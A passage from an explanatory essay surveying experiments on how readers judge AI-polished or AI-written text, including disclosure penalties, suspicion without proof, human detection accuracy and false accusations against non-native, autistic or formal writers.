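The most direct test for the nurse would show readers texts by people like her, in both original and AI-polished versions, without telling them AI was used. In the closest experiments, people made the corrections instead. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compares emails by learners of Japanese with versions rewritten by native speakers. The learners' wording lowered ratings of both competence and warmth, even with nothing said about who the writers were. Human raters penalized it most on fluency. The native speakers may also have changed the emails' level of formality, so grammar may not explain the whole gap.

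There is less evidence on disabled writers. *Presentation matters* (2024) compared stories by 28 Dutch high school students with dyslexia and 29 without. Teachers gave the dyslexic students' stories lower marks for general quality, but the marks no longer differed once the researchers had corrected the spelling and punctuation. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest difference, and the teachers were judging the stories rather than their authors. Still, the result is encouraging for writers who want only light help, since a chatbot can easily correct their spelling without making them sound richer or more extreme.

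AI can also teach people to write better instead of writing for them, though that seems to close less of the gap. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (Rudinger, Ki and colleagues, 2026), 234 native speakers of Spanish, German or Chinese learned new English slang, such as "delulu" and "crash out", and used it in messages to an imaginary friend. Native English speakers rated the messages higher when the writers had read an AI explanation of the word than when they had no help, but still rated messages by native speakers significantly higher. The learners also tended to overestimate how well they had done, which suggests that people in the nurse's position may struggle to tell when they need help.

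### Drifting toward American English

AI can change second-language writing even when there is little to correct. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, and others received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. In the second group, AI text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one.

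With AI suggestions, the Indian and American texts became more alike, mainly because the Indians' writing became closer to how Americans wrote unaided. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell which country a writer came from. On the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 people who wrote with AI were Indian. The AI had therefore removed nearly all the signs the classifier could use.

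Grammar correction doesn't seem to be the reason. AI did not significantly reduce the errors in the Indian essays, and it affected what people wrote as well as how they wrote it. One participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, who used the suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets and "joyous celebrations". The first food the AI suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The study had no readers, so it can't show whether the more American versions would have earned their writers more respect. The tool also kept suggesting the next few words as people wrote, which may influence them more than asking AI once to correct a finished text.

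Rewriting a finished text hides its author's origin less completely. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained language models to guess authors' first language from the abstracts of computing papers, choosing among eight groups that included both British and American English. For papers from before 2016, the models scored about 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.13. After another model rewrote the abstracts, the scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, still well above guessing. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, one of the trained models recognized only 11% of British authors, down from 56%. It recognized more of the Americans than before because it labeled more texts American. Software trained for the task can find traces that Ms. Hall would miss, so the nurse's polished letter may well look entirely native to her.

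### What hiding a background costs

Passing for someone else has a drawback, even for a writer who benefits from it. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of how Black users experience AI-supported writing tools, describes a participant whose word processor kept marking phrases as wrong and replacing them. "This isn't what I wanted to say", the participant recalled thinking, before going back to redo the sentence. The participant first suggested separate modes for creative and academic writing, then decided that this would still exclude people because it would tie academic writing to standard English. The nurse may be glad to lose her mistakes in English, but a writer who uses a dialect on purpose loses wording they chose.

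Readers can also learn less about the sender from a polished text. In Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues' (2025) *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, LLM rewriting mostly preserved the content of texts but reduced variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21–50%. It also strengthened patterns associated with dominant groups and weakened other patterns.

AI polishing can hide hostility in the same way. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had small open models polish online comments, then used software trained on human judgments to identify the most hostile senders. When half of the senders polished their messages, the software identified 73% of the hostile senders who had written unaided, but only 6% of those who had used AI. The model behind these figures rewrote about a third of the words. Another model, which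 changed only a tenth, preserved nearly all the signs of hostility. Human readers may notice clues that the software misses. But if they miss these signs too, a landlord who dislikes foreigners could turn a tenant away politely, and the tenant would have less evidence of the reason.

The nurse's polish and the landlord's both obscure what is going on, so it is hard to say whether masking reduces discrimination. The answer depends partly on what the reader objected to. If Ms. Hall marked the nurse down because she had to read the sentences twice, the corrected letter fixes a real problem and there is no prejudice for it to hide. If she avoids hiring foreigners, the letter only keeps her from recognizing that the nurse is one. The nurse may still get an interview that she would otherwise have lost, in which case masking has prevented one act of discrimination without changing Ms. Hall's attitude.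 The blind experiments can't separate these cases because AI made the writing both clearer and more native-sounding.

Masking a writer's background also works only when that background shows mainly in the prose. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' study saw paragraphs with no name, school or address, but most job letters include all three. A Nigerian or Polish surname on a flawless letter may undo much of the masking. If most second-language applicants use chatbots to polish their letters, those who do not, perhaps because they distrust chatbots or do not have one, will stand out more than they used to.

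If Ms. Hall invites the nurse to an interview, she will hear an accent she would not have expected from the letter. If she dislikes foreigners, the nurse may have spent a morning traveling to the interview only to be rejected, when she would otherwise have been rejected by email. But Ms. Hall may also spend half an hour hearing how the nurse handles a crowded emergency room, which is better evidence about her nursing than either version of the letter.

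## Experiments in which readers are told that AI was used

Readers in the blind experiments gave the writer credit for everything on the page. To find out how much credit readers still give when they know about the AI, researchers show everyone the same text and tell a randomly chosen group that AI helped. The two groups should have about the same number of harsh judges, so a clear gap between their average ratings, called the disclosure penalty, has to come from what the researchers told them.

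### What the comparison group hears

The size of the penalty depends partly on what researchers tell the comparison group. Telling these readers nothing is closest to real life, but some will suspect a chatbot was used anyway and lower their ratings, which makes the penalty look smaller. Telling them that a person wrote every word removes that doubt, but it can make the penalty look larger because some readers give higher ratings to a human author.

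Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, found such rewards in an experiment with 261 Japanese participants. GPT-4o wrote every text in the study, but the researchers told some participants, after they had read a text, that AI had contributed 0% of it. Many of these readers then thought more highly of the author, and one described the author of a report as "very intelligent, capable, and sincere".

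Who tells readers about the AI also matters. In some experiments the researcher tells them, so they never see the writer admit to using it. In others the writer discloses it and might earn some credit for honesty, but any such credit has not been enough to cancel the penalty for using AI.

### Trust, competence and laziness

In all thirteen of their experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) puts the total at more than 5,000 participants and gives the size of the drop in three cases. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. None of these cases is much like a letter, and a student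 may object to software deciding a grade for reasons that don't apply to software helping with a nurse's English. Trust also fell in a closer case, in which a job applicant admitted to writing a cover letter with AI.

In a later experiment, Schilke and Reimann (2026, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*) used a letter that the recipient would certainly care about. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a dismissal notice from the managing director to a coworker. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other half saw only a spinning loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. The estimate is rough because there were so few participants, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from just above zero to nearly 0.9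 standard deviations.

Schilke and Reimann think readers react in two steps. They first notice, almost automatically, that using AI is not how people normally do this job. That prompts them to ask whether the person is committed to the work and whether the message is authentic, and doubts about either reduce trust. Participants' ratings of the director fit this sequence. But the researchers measured these impressions without changing them one at a time, so, as they acknowledge, they can't show which came first. A participant who disliked the director for any reason would probably have rated him lower on everything.

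*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) compared different amounts of AI help. Its 547 participants each read either a work email or a social media post in which a person called JT argued for remote work. The researchers then told them who had written it. The table shows how much participants trusted JT, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What readers heard about the text | Social media post | Work email |
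|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it without AI | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT used AI to help refine and present the ideas | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| AI wrote it, with no help or oversight from JT | 4.15 | 4.11 |

When AI wrote everything, JT lost about 1.4 points for both the post and the email. AI assistance reduced trust by 0.79 points for the post but by only 0.15 for the email, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

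The paradox in the title concerns what the same people said about disclosure in general. They rated its importance at 5.40 out of 7. They also rated how they would view a text if its writer disclosed AI help, and averaged 4.17, where 4 meant neither more negatively nor more positively. So they did not expect to hold it against the writer. They were about right for the work email but underestimated their own reaction to the post.

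Some researchers study reactions to AI use without showing participants any writing. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied what people think of colleagues who use AI at work, whether for writing or for something else. Dolan (2025) describes their four experiments in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who got help from AI, got help from another person, or worked alone. They judged the AI users lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups, so getting help doesn't fully explain the penalty. The researchers varied the employees' age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions, and the penalty appeared regardless.

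A lower opinion of people who use AI need not lead to a decision against them. In another of the experiments, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer the candidate who never used it, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user. Mentioning AI in an application could therefore help or hurt the applicant, depending on who reads it.

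### Ratings of the text itself

Telling readers that AI was used also lowers their opinion of the text itself, even when the words are the same. The largest body of evidence comes from sixteen experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, with 27,491 participants. In most of them, people read a poem or story by ChatGPT and rated its quality, its creativity and how much they enjoyed it. Some were told that ChatGPT had written it, and others that the writer was human, such as "a poet" or a participant in an earlier study. The AI label reduced ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. A story that would have scored 5.0 out of 7 would get about 4.7.

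In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, the three researchers spent much of the project trying to eliminate this drop. They varied the writing's point of view, emotional tone and format. They also had participants judge the writing on its coherence and logic instead of as art, or read about how capable AI had become, and they gave the software a name and a gender. According to Dolan (2026), none of these changes worked reliably. The few exceptions were small. The *Online Appendix* reports a smaller penalty in ratings of creativity and enjoyment, but not quality, when the characters were aliens instead of humans. Animal characters made no difference.

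Readers also rated the AI-labeled stories as less authentic and thought less effort had gone into them. In one experiment with 2,753 participants, the penalty disappeared when the researchers adjusted for perceived authenticity and became a slight advantage when they adjusted for perceived effort. This fits the idea that readers value the work behind a text. But readers who simply disliked the label might have given low marks for effort and authenticity as well as quality, and the adjustment can't rule that out.

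In an experiment reported in *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read practical advice that ChatGPT had written. Those who knew this found it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic than those who thought another online worker had written it. They also recommended following less of it.

Comparing the 6% drop for stories with the 16–20% drops in trust can't show whether readers blame the writer more than the text, because percentage drops on a scale that starts at 1 are partly arbitrary. JT's loss of 0.79 points from 5.59 is 14% counting from zero and 17% counting from the lowest possible score. Sahebi and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because the same readers judged both JT and the information. AI assistance reduced trust in JT overall, but it did not significantly reduce how likely readers were to use the text in forming their own opinion. This suggests that readers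 can think less of someone for using AI and still find the message useful, although the second measure was a single question and may have missed a small drop.

### Correcting, co-writing and drafting

Most experiments in which readers learn how much the AI did suggest that it matters whether the AI only corrected the writer's English. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that readers rated writing lower when they knew AI had helped, especially if it had produced new content instead of editing existing text. Glikson and Asscher's 2023 results on apologies also showed an advantage for light help.

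Nakano and colleagues varied the amount of AI use most finely. Each participant read four texts and rated the author of each. Participants then saw a message that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They rated the author again and explained any change. Ratings fell further as the percentage rose, and trust fell nearly twice as steeply as competence.

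Readers' explanations varied with the stated AI share. Of 183 comments that treated the AI as an acceptable assistant, 125 concerned texts with a share below 50%. Of 103 comments about laziness or lack of effort, 77 concerned texts with a share of at least 50%. Another 132 comments called the writing mechanical or unnatural. These readers had already read the same sentences and rated the author without knowing about the AI, so at least some probably noticed the stiffness only because they were now looking for it.

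Two sets of results suggest the opposite. Schilke and Reimann tried gentler disclosures, such as saying that the person had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output, and trust still fell. Raj and his co-authors told some readers that a person had written a story using AI as a tool. Those readers judged it as harshly as readers who were told that ChatGPT had written it alone, even when it was really an award-winning story by a human.

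One reason for the disagreement may be that many readers take an AI label to mean that no human supervised the writing. Sahebi and colleagues cite a 2024 study of news headlines by Altay and Gilardi, whose participants made this assumption. Readers in the study by Nakano and colleagues had less reason to make it because they could see which sentences were supposedly the AI's. A disclosure such as "I used ChatGPT to correct my English" might likewise do less harm than "written with AI".

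More detail can also backfire. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed version reduced trust, measured by a questionnaire and by whether people subscribed. News readers may take a short label as routine and worry only when they see a list of what the AI did. The result may not apply to the nurse, because a letter writer can say in five words that the AI fixed the grammar.

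Explaining why one used AI does not seem to fully prevent readers from thinking less of the writer, at least in personal messages. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people thought less of someone who used AI for such a message even when that person gave good reasons, was honest about it and finished the message themselves. They saw the sender as lazier, less caring, less authentic and less trustworthy.

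### Letters to friends and emails to colleagues

Theories about effort and sincerity predict that AI help should do the most harm where the writing is supposed to show care. Nakano and colleagues tested this across six kinds of writing, using three texts of each kind:

| Kind of writing | Examples |
|---|---|
| Interacting | A thank-you letter, a letter to a friend in the hospital |
| Convincing | A campaign speech, an apology to resolve a conflict |
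| Reflecting | A diary entry, thoughts on one's career |
| Describing | An encyclopedia entry, a guide to new equipment |
| Exploring | A policy report, a blog post about a book |
| Imagining | A passage from a novel, a prose poem |

Participants answered each question on a scale from −3 to +3. Ratings of how caring and how likable the author was fell about half a point more per question for letters to fictional friends than for descriptive texts, and ratings of trust fell about a third of a point more.

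Competence showed the reverse pattern. The researchers write that AI "boosted perceived competence" in persuasive and interpersonal writing, but their figures show that perceived competence still fell, though by less than for descriptive texts. That makes sense if readers take an encyclopedia entry mainly as evidence of the writer's knowledge, which AI use undermines, but rarely read a get-well letter to judge the sender's intelligence.

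The researchers counted the apology as persuasion, so their grouping may understate how negatively readers react to AI in personal writing. One participant who learned that AI had contributed 10% of the apology questioned whether it was "truly sincere". A reader of equipment instructions with the same AI share said it changed nothing, because the AI seemed only to have filled in missing parts.

Other studies also found that people judge AI use less harshly for practical tasks. The Kent researchers found far less criticism of people who used AI to write code or organize schedules. In Reif and colleagues' last experiment, with 1,006 participants, the penalty disappeared when the job was to send personalized emails, and participants thought AI users were slightly better suited to it. When the job was to write notes by hand, participants who didn't use AI themselves thought that candidates who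 did were lazier and a worse fit.

If Ms. Hall reads the nurse's cover letter partly as a sign of interest in the job, learning that AI was used should lower her opinion of the AI-drafted version, with its "genuine passion for elder care," more than her opinion of the AI-corrected one.

### Readers who use AI themselves

Readers who know more about AI are generally more forgiving. In Nakano and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves better at recognizing AI lowered their trust less steeply as AI's share of the writing rose. Those who considered themselves good at using AI likewise lowered their ratings of the writer's competence less steeply. Schilke and Reimann pooled the data from their 2025 experiments and found a smaller penalty among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

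Reimann and Reif's team differ on whether the penalty ever reaches zero. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it frequently. Reif and colleagues found that frequent users were less likely to think AI users lazy, and in the hiring experiment, managers who often used AI leaned toward the candidate who used it too. They could both be right, because they measured different things. A manager who uses a chatbot every day may not think the nurse lazy for using one, and may even expect her to work faster, but still rely a little less on what her letter says about her.

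These readers chose for themselves whether to use AI. People who already think well of AI are more likely both to use it and to forgive others for using it, so giving Ms. Hall a chatbot subscription might not make her more lenient.

### Admitting it and getting caught

A writer who hides AI use to avoid losing trust risks being found out. Schilke and Reimann compared people who disclosed their AI use with people whom a third party exposed, for example by running their work through an AI detector. Exposure reduced trust more than disclosure did.

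Long (2025) found a similar difference with public health messages on subjects such as antibiotics and hearing loss. Readers judged an organization less trustworthy and less expert when it disclosed that AI had generated its messages. Their judgments on both were lower still when the organization had not disclosed this and they found out later, and they also saw it as less transparent.

Nakano and colleagues' participants also learned about the AI only after they had formed an opinion of the author. They may have felt fooled, and because they answered the same questions twice within minutes, they could easily guess that the researchers were interested in a change. Both would make the drop larger than if the author had mentioned the AI at the top of the page.

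Even so, a writer who cares only about ratings may still do better by staying silent. Suppose that disclosing lowers the nurse's rating by 0.5 points, as in the earlier invented example, and that getting caught lowers it by 0.8. If the chance that Ms. Hall finds out is p, silence lowers the rating by 0.8 × p on average, which is less than 0.5 as long as p is below 0.625. Few employers investigate a cover letter closely enough to catch five in eight of the applicants who used AI. Sahebi and colleagues worry about this incentive, and in their 2026 article Schilke and Reimann argue that organizations which require disclosure need to enforce it, or the people who comply will lose trust while others keep it. In the 2025 experiments, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so requiring it doesn't seem to remove the penalty.

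The calculation leaves out the nurse's conscience. It also assumes that an employer who has no proof holds nothing against her.

### Results with no penalty

Several experiments, or parts of them, found no clear penalty, including those with JT's AI-assisted work email and the one-line news disclosure. In one of Raj and colleagues' experiments, with 2,755 participants, the label reduced enjoyment but had no significant effect on ratings of quality or creativity in the main analysis. A German experiment with texts about nutrition, which PsyPost reported in November 2026, also found no penalty.

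The simplest explanation is that people overlooked the label. This is plausible for the nutrition texts, because only about 42% of participants noticed the mention of a source. Some readers miss the authorship even when an experiment states it plainly. Right after reading about JT, 18% of the AI-assisted group and 22% of the AI-only group could not correctly say who had written the text, compared with 4% of those told that JT had written it alone. Sahebi and colleagues excluded these people from the main analysis but found the same pattern when they included them.

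Inattention can't explain the result for the work email, though, because everyone in the main analysis had passed that check. It doesn't explain the news result either. Readers who were shown a one-line disclosure checked the sources more often than readers who were shown none, so many of them must have noticed it. They seem to have become more careful without trusting the article less.

Low stakes alone probably don't explain why JT's email about remote work drew no penalty. Nobody loses anything if the email is insincere, whereas someone who receives a dismissal notice loses a job. But participants had even less at stake when they read ChatGPT's poems and stories, and those experiments repeatedly found a penalty.

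The kind of writing explains more. Sahebi and colleagues recruited all their participants in the same way and used the same descriptions of the AI's role, yet AI assistance hurt the post much more than the email. The confidence interval calculated from the published averages runs from a drop of about 0.5 points to a drop of about 1.1 for the post, and from a slight gain to a drop of about 0.4 for the email. AI assistance may well have hurt the email by an amount the study was too small to detect, but probably not as much as it hurt the post. The researchers had written the post in a more casual style than the email, to suit the medium, so readers may have been reacting to AI help with chatty, personal prose rather than to social media as such.

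The experiments could make the penalty look larger than it is in daily life, because participants judge strangers about whom they know almost nothing else. Reif points out that an employee with a long record of hard work might suffer less from using AI. The nurse's colleagues have seen her in the emergency room and can weigh that against an AI-polished email, whereas Ms. Hall has only the letter to judge by.

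### Whether the penalty is shrinking

Schilke and Reimann's theory predicts that the penalty will fade. If trust drops because AI use seems unusual, it should drop less when nearly everybody writes with AI. Readers might still doubt the writer's effort and sincerity, but nothing would prompt them to think about those doubts. If the penalty comes from doubts about sincerity alone, there is less reason to expect it to fade, since people were suspicious of apologies written by someone else long before chatbots existed.

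In YouGov's surveys, the share of American adults who never write with AI fell from 60% to 51% in about a year. If only these people penalized writers for using AI, and their attitudes stayed the same, the average penalty would have shrunk by 15%. This estimate is probably too high, because Schilke and Reimann found that frequent users also lose trust, and people who have just started using a chatbot may keep their old opinions for a while.

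There is little direct evidence on whether the penalty will last. Raj told Dolan that the drop in story ratings persisted through roughly two years of data collection, which began in March 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. That counts against the idea that it was only a reaction to a new technology. But the researchers changed the stories and moved to a newer version of ChatGPT during that time, so when two of the experiments gave different results about first-person writing, they could not tell whether the texts, the better model or the passage of time was responsible. They leave open whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse.

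Comparing studies from different years also doesn't show whether the penalty for disclosing AI use has changed. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes a 2022 paper in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in news, and Sahebi and colleagues still found a penalty in 2026. AI writing improved enormously in between, so readers can't have been objecting only to bad prose. But one team studied news and the other a message from JT, and their readers, labels and questions differed too. Those differences could easily obscure a decline or an increase in the penalty.

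To track whether the penalty changes over time, researchers would have to show the same text with the same labels to similar readers every year or two. Schilke and Reimann have published the materials for their dismissal-notice experiment, so others could repeat it. But each round would need roughly 1,200 participants, far more than the original 94, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the penalty had halved from 0.46 standard deviations.

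## Experiments in which readers suspect AI but cannot be sure

If the nurse doesn't mention her chatbot, Ms. Hall may wonder whether she used one, but will probably never find out. Zhu and Molnar studied this situation in November 2024 by asking 647 American adults to imagine getting an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex. Depending on the scenario, it was a thank-you message from a close friend, an application from a nanny, a cover letter for a job as a data analyst, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four emails, but neither the invitation nor the instructions mentioned AI.

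One group immediately rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The other three groups first read a short description of AI chatbots, then a statement about how Alex had produced the email. The table shows the average ratings on a scale where zero is the average for the whole experiment.

| What readers heard about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
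| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it, and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Readers who knew that Alex had used AI rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower than readers who knew that a human had written the email. This gap is several times the drop that Schilke and Reimann found for the dismissal notice. It may be so large partly because Alex did no work at all, which is a harsher test than having a chatbot correct one's grammar. Readers who were told nothing rated Alex about as highly as those who knew that a human had written the email (a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, far from significant), even though 46% of the participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

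*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment, run seven months later with 654 new participants and more casual texts, including a dating profile and an apology for a canceled dinner. The result was the same. Readers who were told nothing about AI use also assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as someone confirmed to have written without AI. Molnar expected people who often send AI-written messages to be more suspicious of others, but he writes in The Conversation that those who used AI at least every other day were just as trusting when they didn't know about the AI, and slightly more forgiving when they did.

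### What an unsure reader might be expected to think

Zhu and Molnar compare these ratings with a simple formula for a reader who knows that AI is possible but can't tell:

impression = p(human) × impression if human + p(AI) × impression if AI

Suppose Ms. Hall would rate the nurse 5.5 out of 7 if she knew the nurse had written the letter herself and 3.5 if she knew a chatbot had written it. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that a chatbot wrote it and a 60% chance that the nurse did, her rating should be 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 3.5, which is 4.7.

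An applicant who wrote her own letter loses 0.8 points because Ms. Hall can't be sure she did. An applicant who used a chatbot gets 1.2 points more than she would if Ms. Hall knew. If four of every ten applicants use chatbots, this uncertainty shifts a total of 4.8 points from the six who wrote their own letters to the four who didn't.

Zhu and Molnar's readers did not behave like this. On the same scale, the group told nothing would have given Alex about 5.6, and the group told it could be either would have given about 5.1. Solving the formula for the probability of AI that would produce these ratings gives 19.4% for the second group, ranging from 14.3% for the cover letter to 23.8% for the nanny's application. For the group told nothing, the probability is about zero, and even the upper end of the confidence interval is only about 6%.

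The researchers call these impressions overly positive. That is fair for readers who were told nothing about who wrote the message, but less clearly so for those told it could have been a person or AI. The 46% figure counts everyone who had used AI for even one message, including light edits. On average, participants had used it on 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), and presumably not for every message they sent on those days, so a 19% chance that a chatbot wrote a whole email is not obviously too low. Participants also guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI for messages. Zhu and Molnar consider this an underestimate because the figure in their sample was higher, but people who take paid online surveys may use AI more than most. YouGov's August 2025 survey suggests that about 40% of American adults wrote with AI at least occasionally, so the guess may have been close.

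A low implied probability can also reflect generosity. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may treat a sender as innocent until proven guilty, because wrongly accusing a friend is worse than being a little naive. A reader who thought there was a 40% chance that Alex had used AI, but gave Alex the benefit of the doubt, would have the same implied probability as one who thought the chance was 20%.

Mentioning that AI might have been used lowered ratings by half a standard deviation compared with saying nothing. A recruiter who has just read an article about chatbot cover letters may therefore rate every applicant slightly lower that morning.

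### One message or many

Each of Zhu and Molnar's participants read a single message, with nothing to compare it to. Older experiments suggest that this matters. In 2019, Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues studied how much people trusted Airbnb hosts based on their profiles. Participants distrusted hosts whose profiles they believed were AI-written when they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, but not when they thought AI had written all of them. The researchers called this the *replicant effect*, after the androids in *Blade Runner* that pass for human. An employer like Ms. Hall, with forty cover letters to read, has such a mixture in front of her, so she may be more suspicious than Zhu and Molnar's participants were, even of the same letter.

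Suspicion can also hurt a writer whom AI is otherwise helping. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) had people chat in pairs with "smart replies", suggested answers like Gmail's. According to *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, the suggestions sped up conversations and, under some conditions, made partners seem more cooperative and closer to each other. But in some cases, people rated partners more harshly when they suspected them of using smart replies. The evidence for this harm is weaker than the evidence that smart replies improved the tone, because the researchers could control who had the suggestions but not who suspected whom. Someone who already finds a partner cold may conclude that software is writing the answers. PsyPost (2023) also reports that conversations became more negative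 when the software offered only negative replies.

### How well people recognize AI text

Most readers who suspect AI are little better than chance at telling who used it. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) tested 4,600 participants in six experiments, using self-descriptions of the kind found in online profiles. Participants were right 50–52% of the time. They took first-person pronouns and words about family as signs of a human writer, although the AI texts contained just as many. AI text that exploited these beliefs could seem more human than text written by people.

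A small group of readers recognizes AI writing far better than most. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine native English speakers to judge nonfiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and half were written by AI models under the same titles. The four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who often wrote or edited with AI flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

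These percentages have very different consequences for the people accused. Suppose chatbots wrote 20 of 100 letters and readers judge letters as accurately as they judged articles.

| Reader | AI letters flagged (of 20) | Human letters flagged (of 80) | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely writes with AI | 11 | 42 | About four in five |
| Often writes with AI | 19 | 3 | About one in seven |

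The inexperienced reader's suspicion is almost useless as evidence, because humans wrote four-fifths of the letters. The experienced reader's suspicion is quite good evidence, though probably not enough alone to justify rejecting someone.

Real letters are likely to be harder to judge, because AI wrote these articles from little more than a title, whereas the nurse's corrected letter has her own facts in her own order. The experienced group was also tiny, and the researchers recruited four of its members because they resembled a fifth who had already done almost perfectly. Even so, one of these readers flagged only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model, because its contractions and slang seemed human. When the researchers told o1-pro which signs of AI writing to avoid, that reader caught none, although the group's majority vote was still right every time. An employer who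 doesn't trust her own judgment could now ask a chatbot instead, since *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models rival specialized detection software at recognizing AI prose.

### The cues readers cite

Russell and colleagues asked readers to explain every decision. The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure, such as the habit of listing exactly three things, in 36%. They took flawless grammar as a sign of AI because people make more mistakes, whereas the inexperienced readers thought correct grammar was a human trait. The experienced readers knew which words AI overused, while the inexperienced readers flagged nearly any fancy word. They also attributed neutral-sounding articles to AI, which led to many false alarms.

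Outside experiments, people's reasons for suspecting AI contradict each other even more. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed 74 students in Vermont and collected 11,882 notices that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they thought contained AI text. Over 90% of the students felt they could at least sometimes recognize AI writing. Some described it as flowery and others as plain, and some looked for errors while others looked for a lack of them. The students mostly thought AI sounded neutral and unemotional, whereas the Wikipedia editors complained that it was promotional or "too enthusiastic".

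The researchers explain this as a reaction to writing that doesn't fit its setting. People expect feelings from a friend but not from an encyclopedia. This would explain why respondents so often used words like "too" and "overly", and why one objected to grammar "you do not need for texting someone". It might also explain why Zhu and Molnar's participants, once they had heard that AI use was possible, were least suspicious of the cover letter, where formal polish is normal. But the differences between their four scenarios were small and may be due to chance.

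Book reviews suggest that conventional writing can also lead readers to suspect AI. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 reviews with one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers. All six accusations against computer security books concerned study guides for certification exams, which follow the exam syllabus and are formulaic by design. Across all the books, Dibia could classify 36 accusations, and the most common main reason was the prose style (8). Another 7 were based mainly on shallow content, and 7 included no reason. Only 7 were based on something closer to hard evidence, such as odd AI-generated pictures in a coloring book or an author who didn't seem to exist.

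### Who gets wrongly suspected

Two of the books that reviewers accused of being written with AI came out in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT. One reviewer wrote that one of them "read like copied from ChatGPT", which can only have been a complaint about the writing. In most cases, nobody can check an accusation this way. Dibia does not know how many of the other accusations were true, and Morgenstern and colleagues do not say whether the Wikipedia editors were right.

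The experienced readers in the detection study made few false accusations, but 31% of their explanations for those mistakes mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". Anyone who learned a formal, textbook style of English could be falsely accused for the same reason. Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, cites reporting that Nigerian business English helped shape the vocabulary of early chatbots. If so, some Nigerians may sound like ChatGPT because its vocabulary came partly from English like theirs. Whether readers also suspect writers more because of their gender, race or nationality is a separate question.

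Autistic writers may also be at risk of false accusations. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a professor who was falsely accused of using AI for emails and who said such accusations were common for autistic people. An autistic student thought her "formulaic" style had led her professor to wrongly accuse her. These individual reports don't show that readers accuse autistic people more often than others. But if readers treat unexpected formality or a lack of emotion as a sign of AI, people who naturally write that way have reason to worry.

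Some accusations of AI use may have little to do with the text, and a writer can't disprove those by pointing to her sentences. Morgenstern and colleagues showed the students an exchange in which one person says that ghosting someone is never acceptable, a second says it's more complicated than that, and the first replies that "this feels very chatgpt". Many students looked for clues in the second person's wording. Others thought the first person just wanted to win the argument, and one said such a remark "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up".

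### Whether readers are still so trusting

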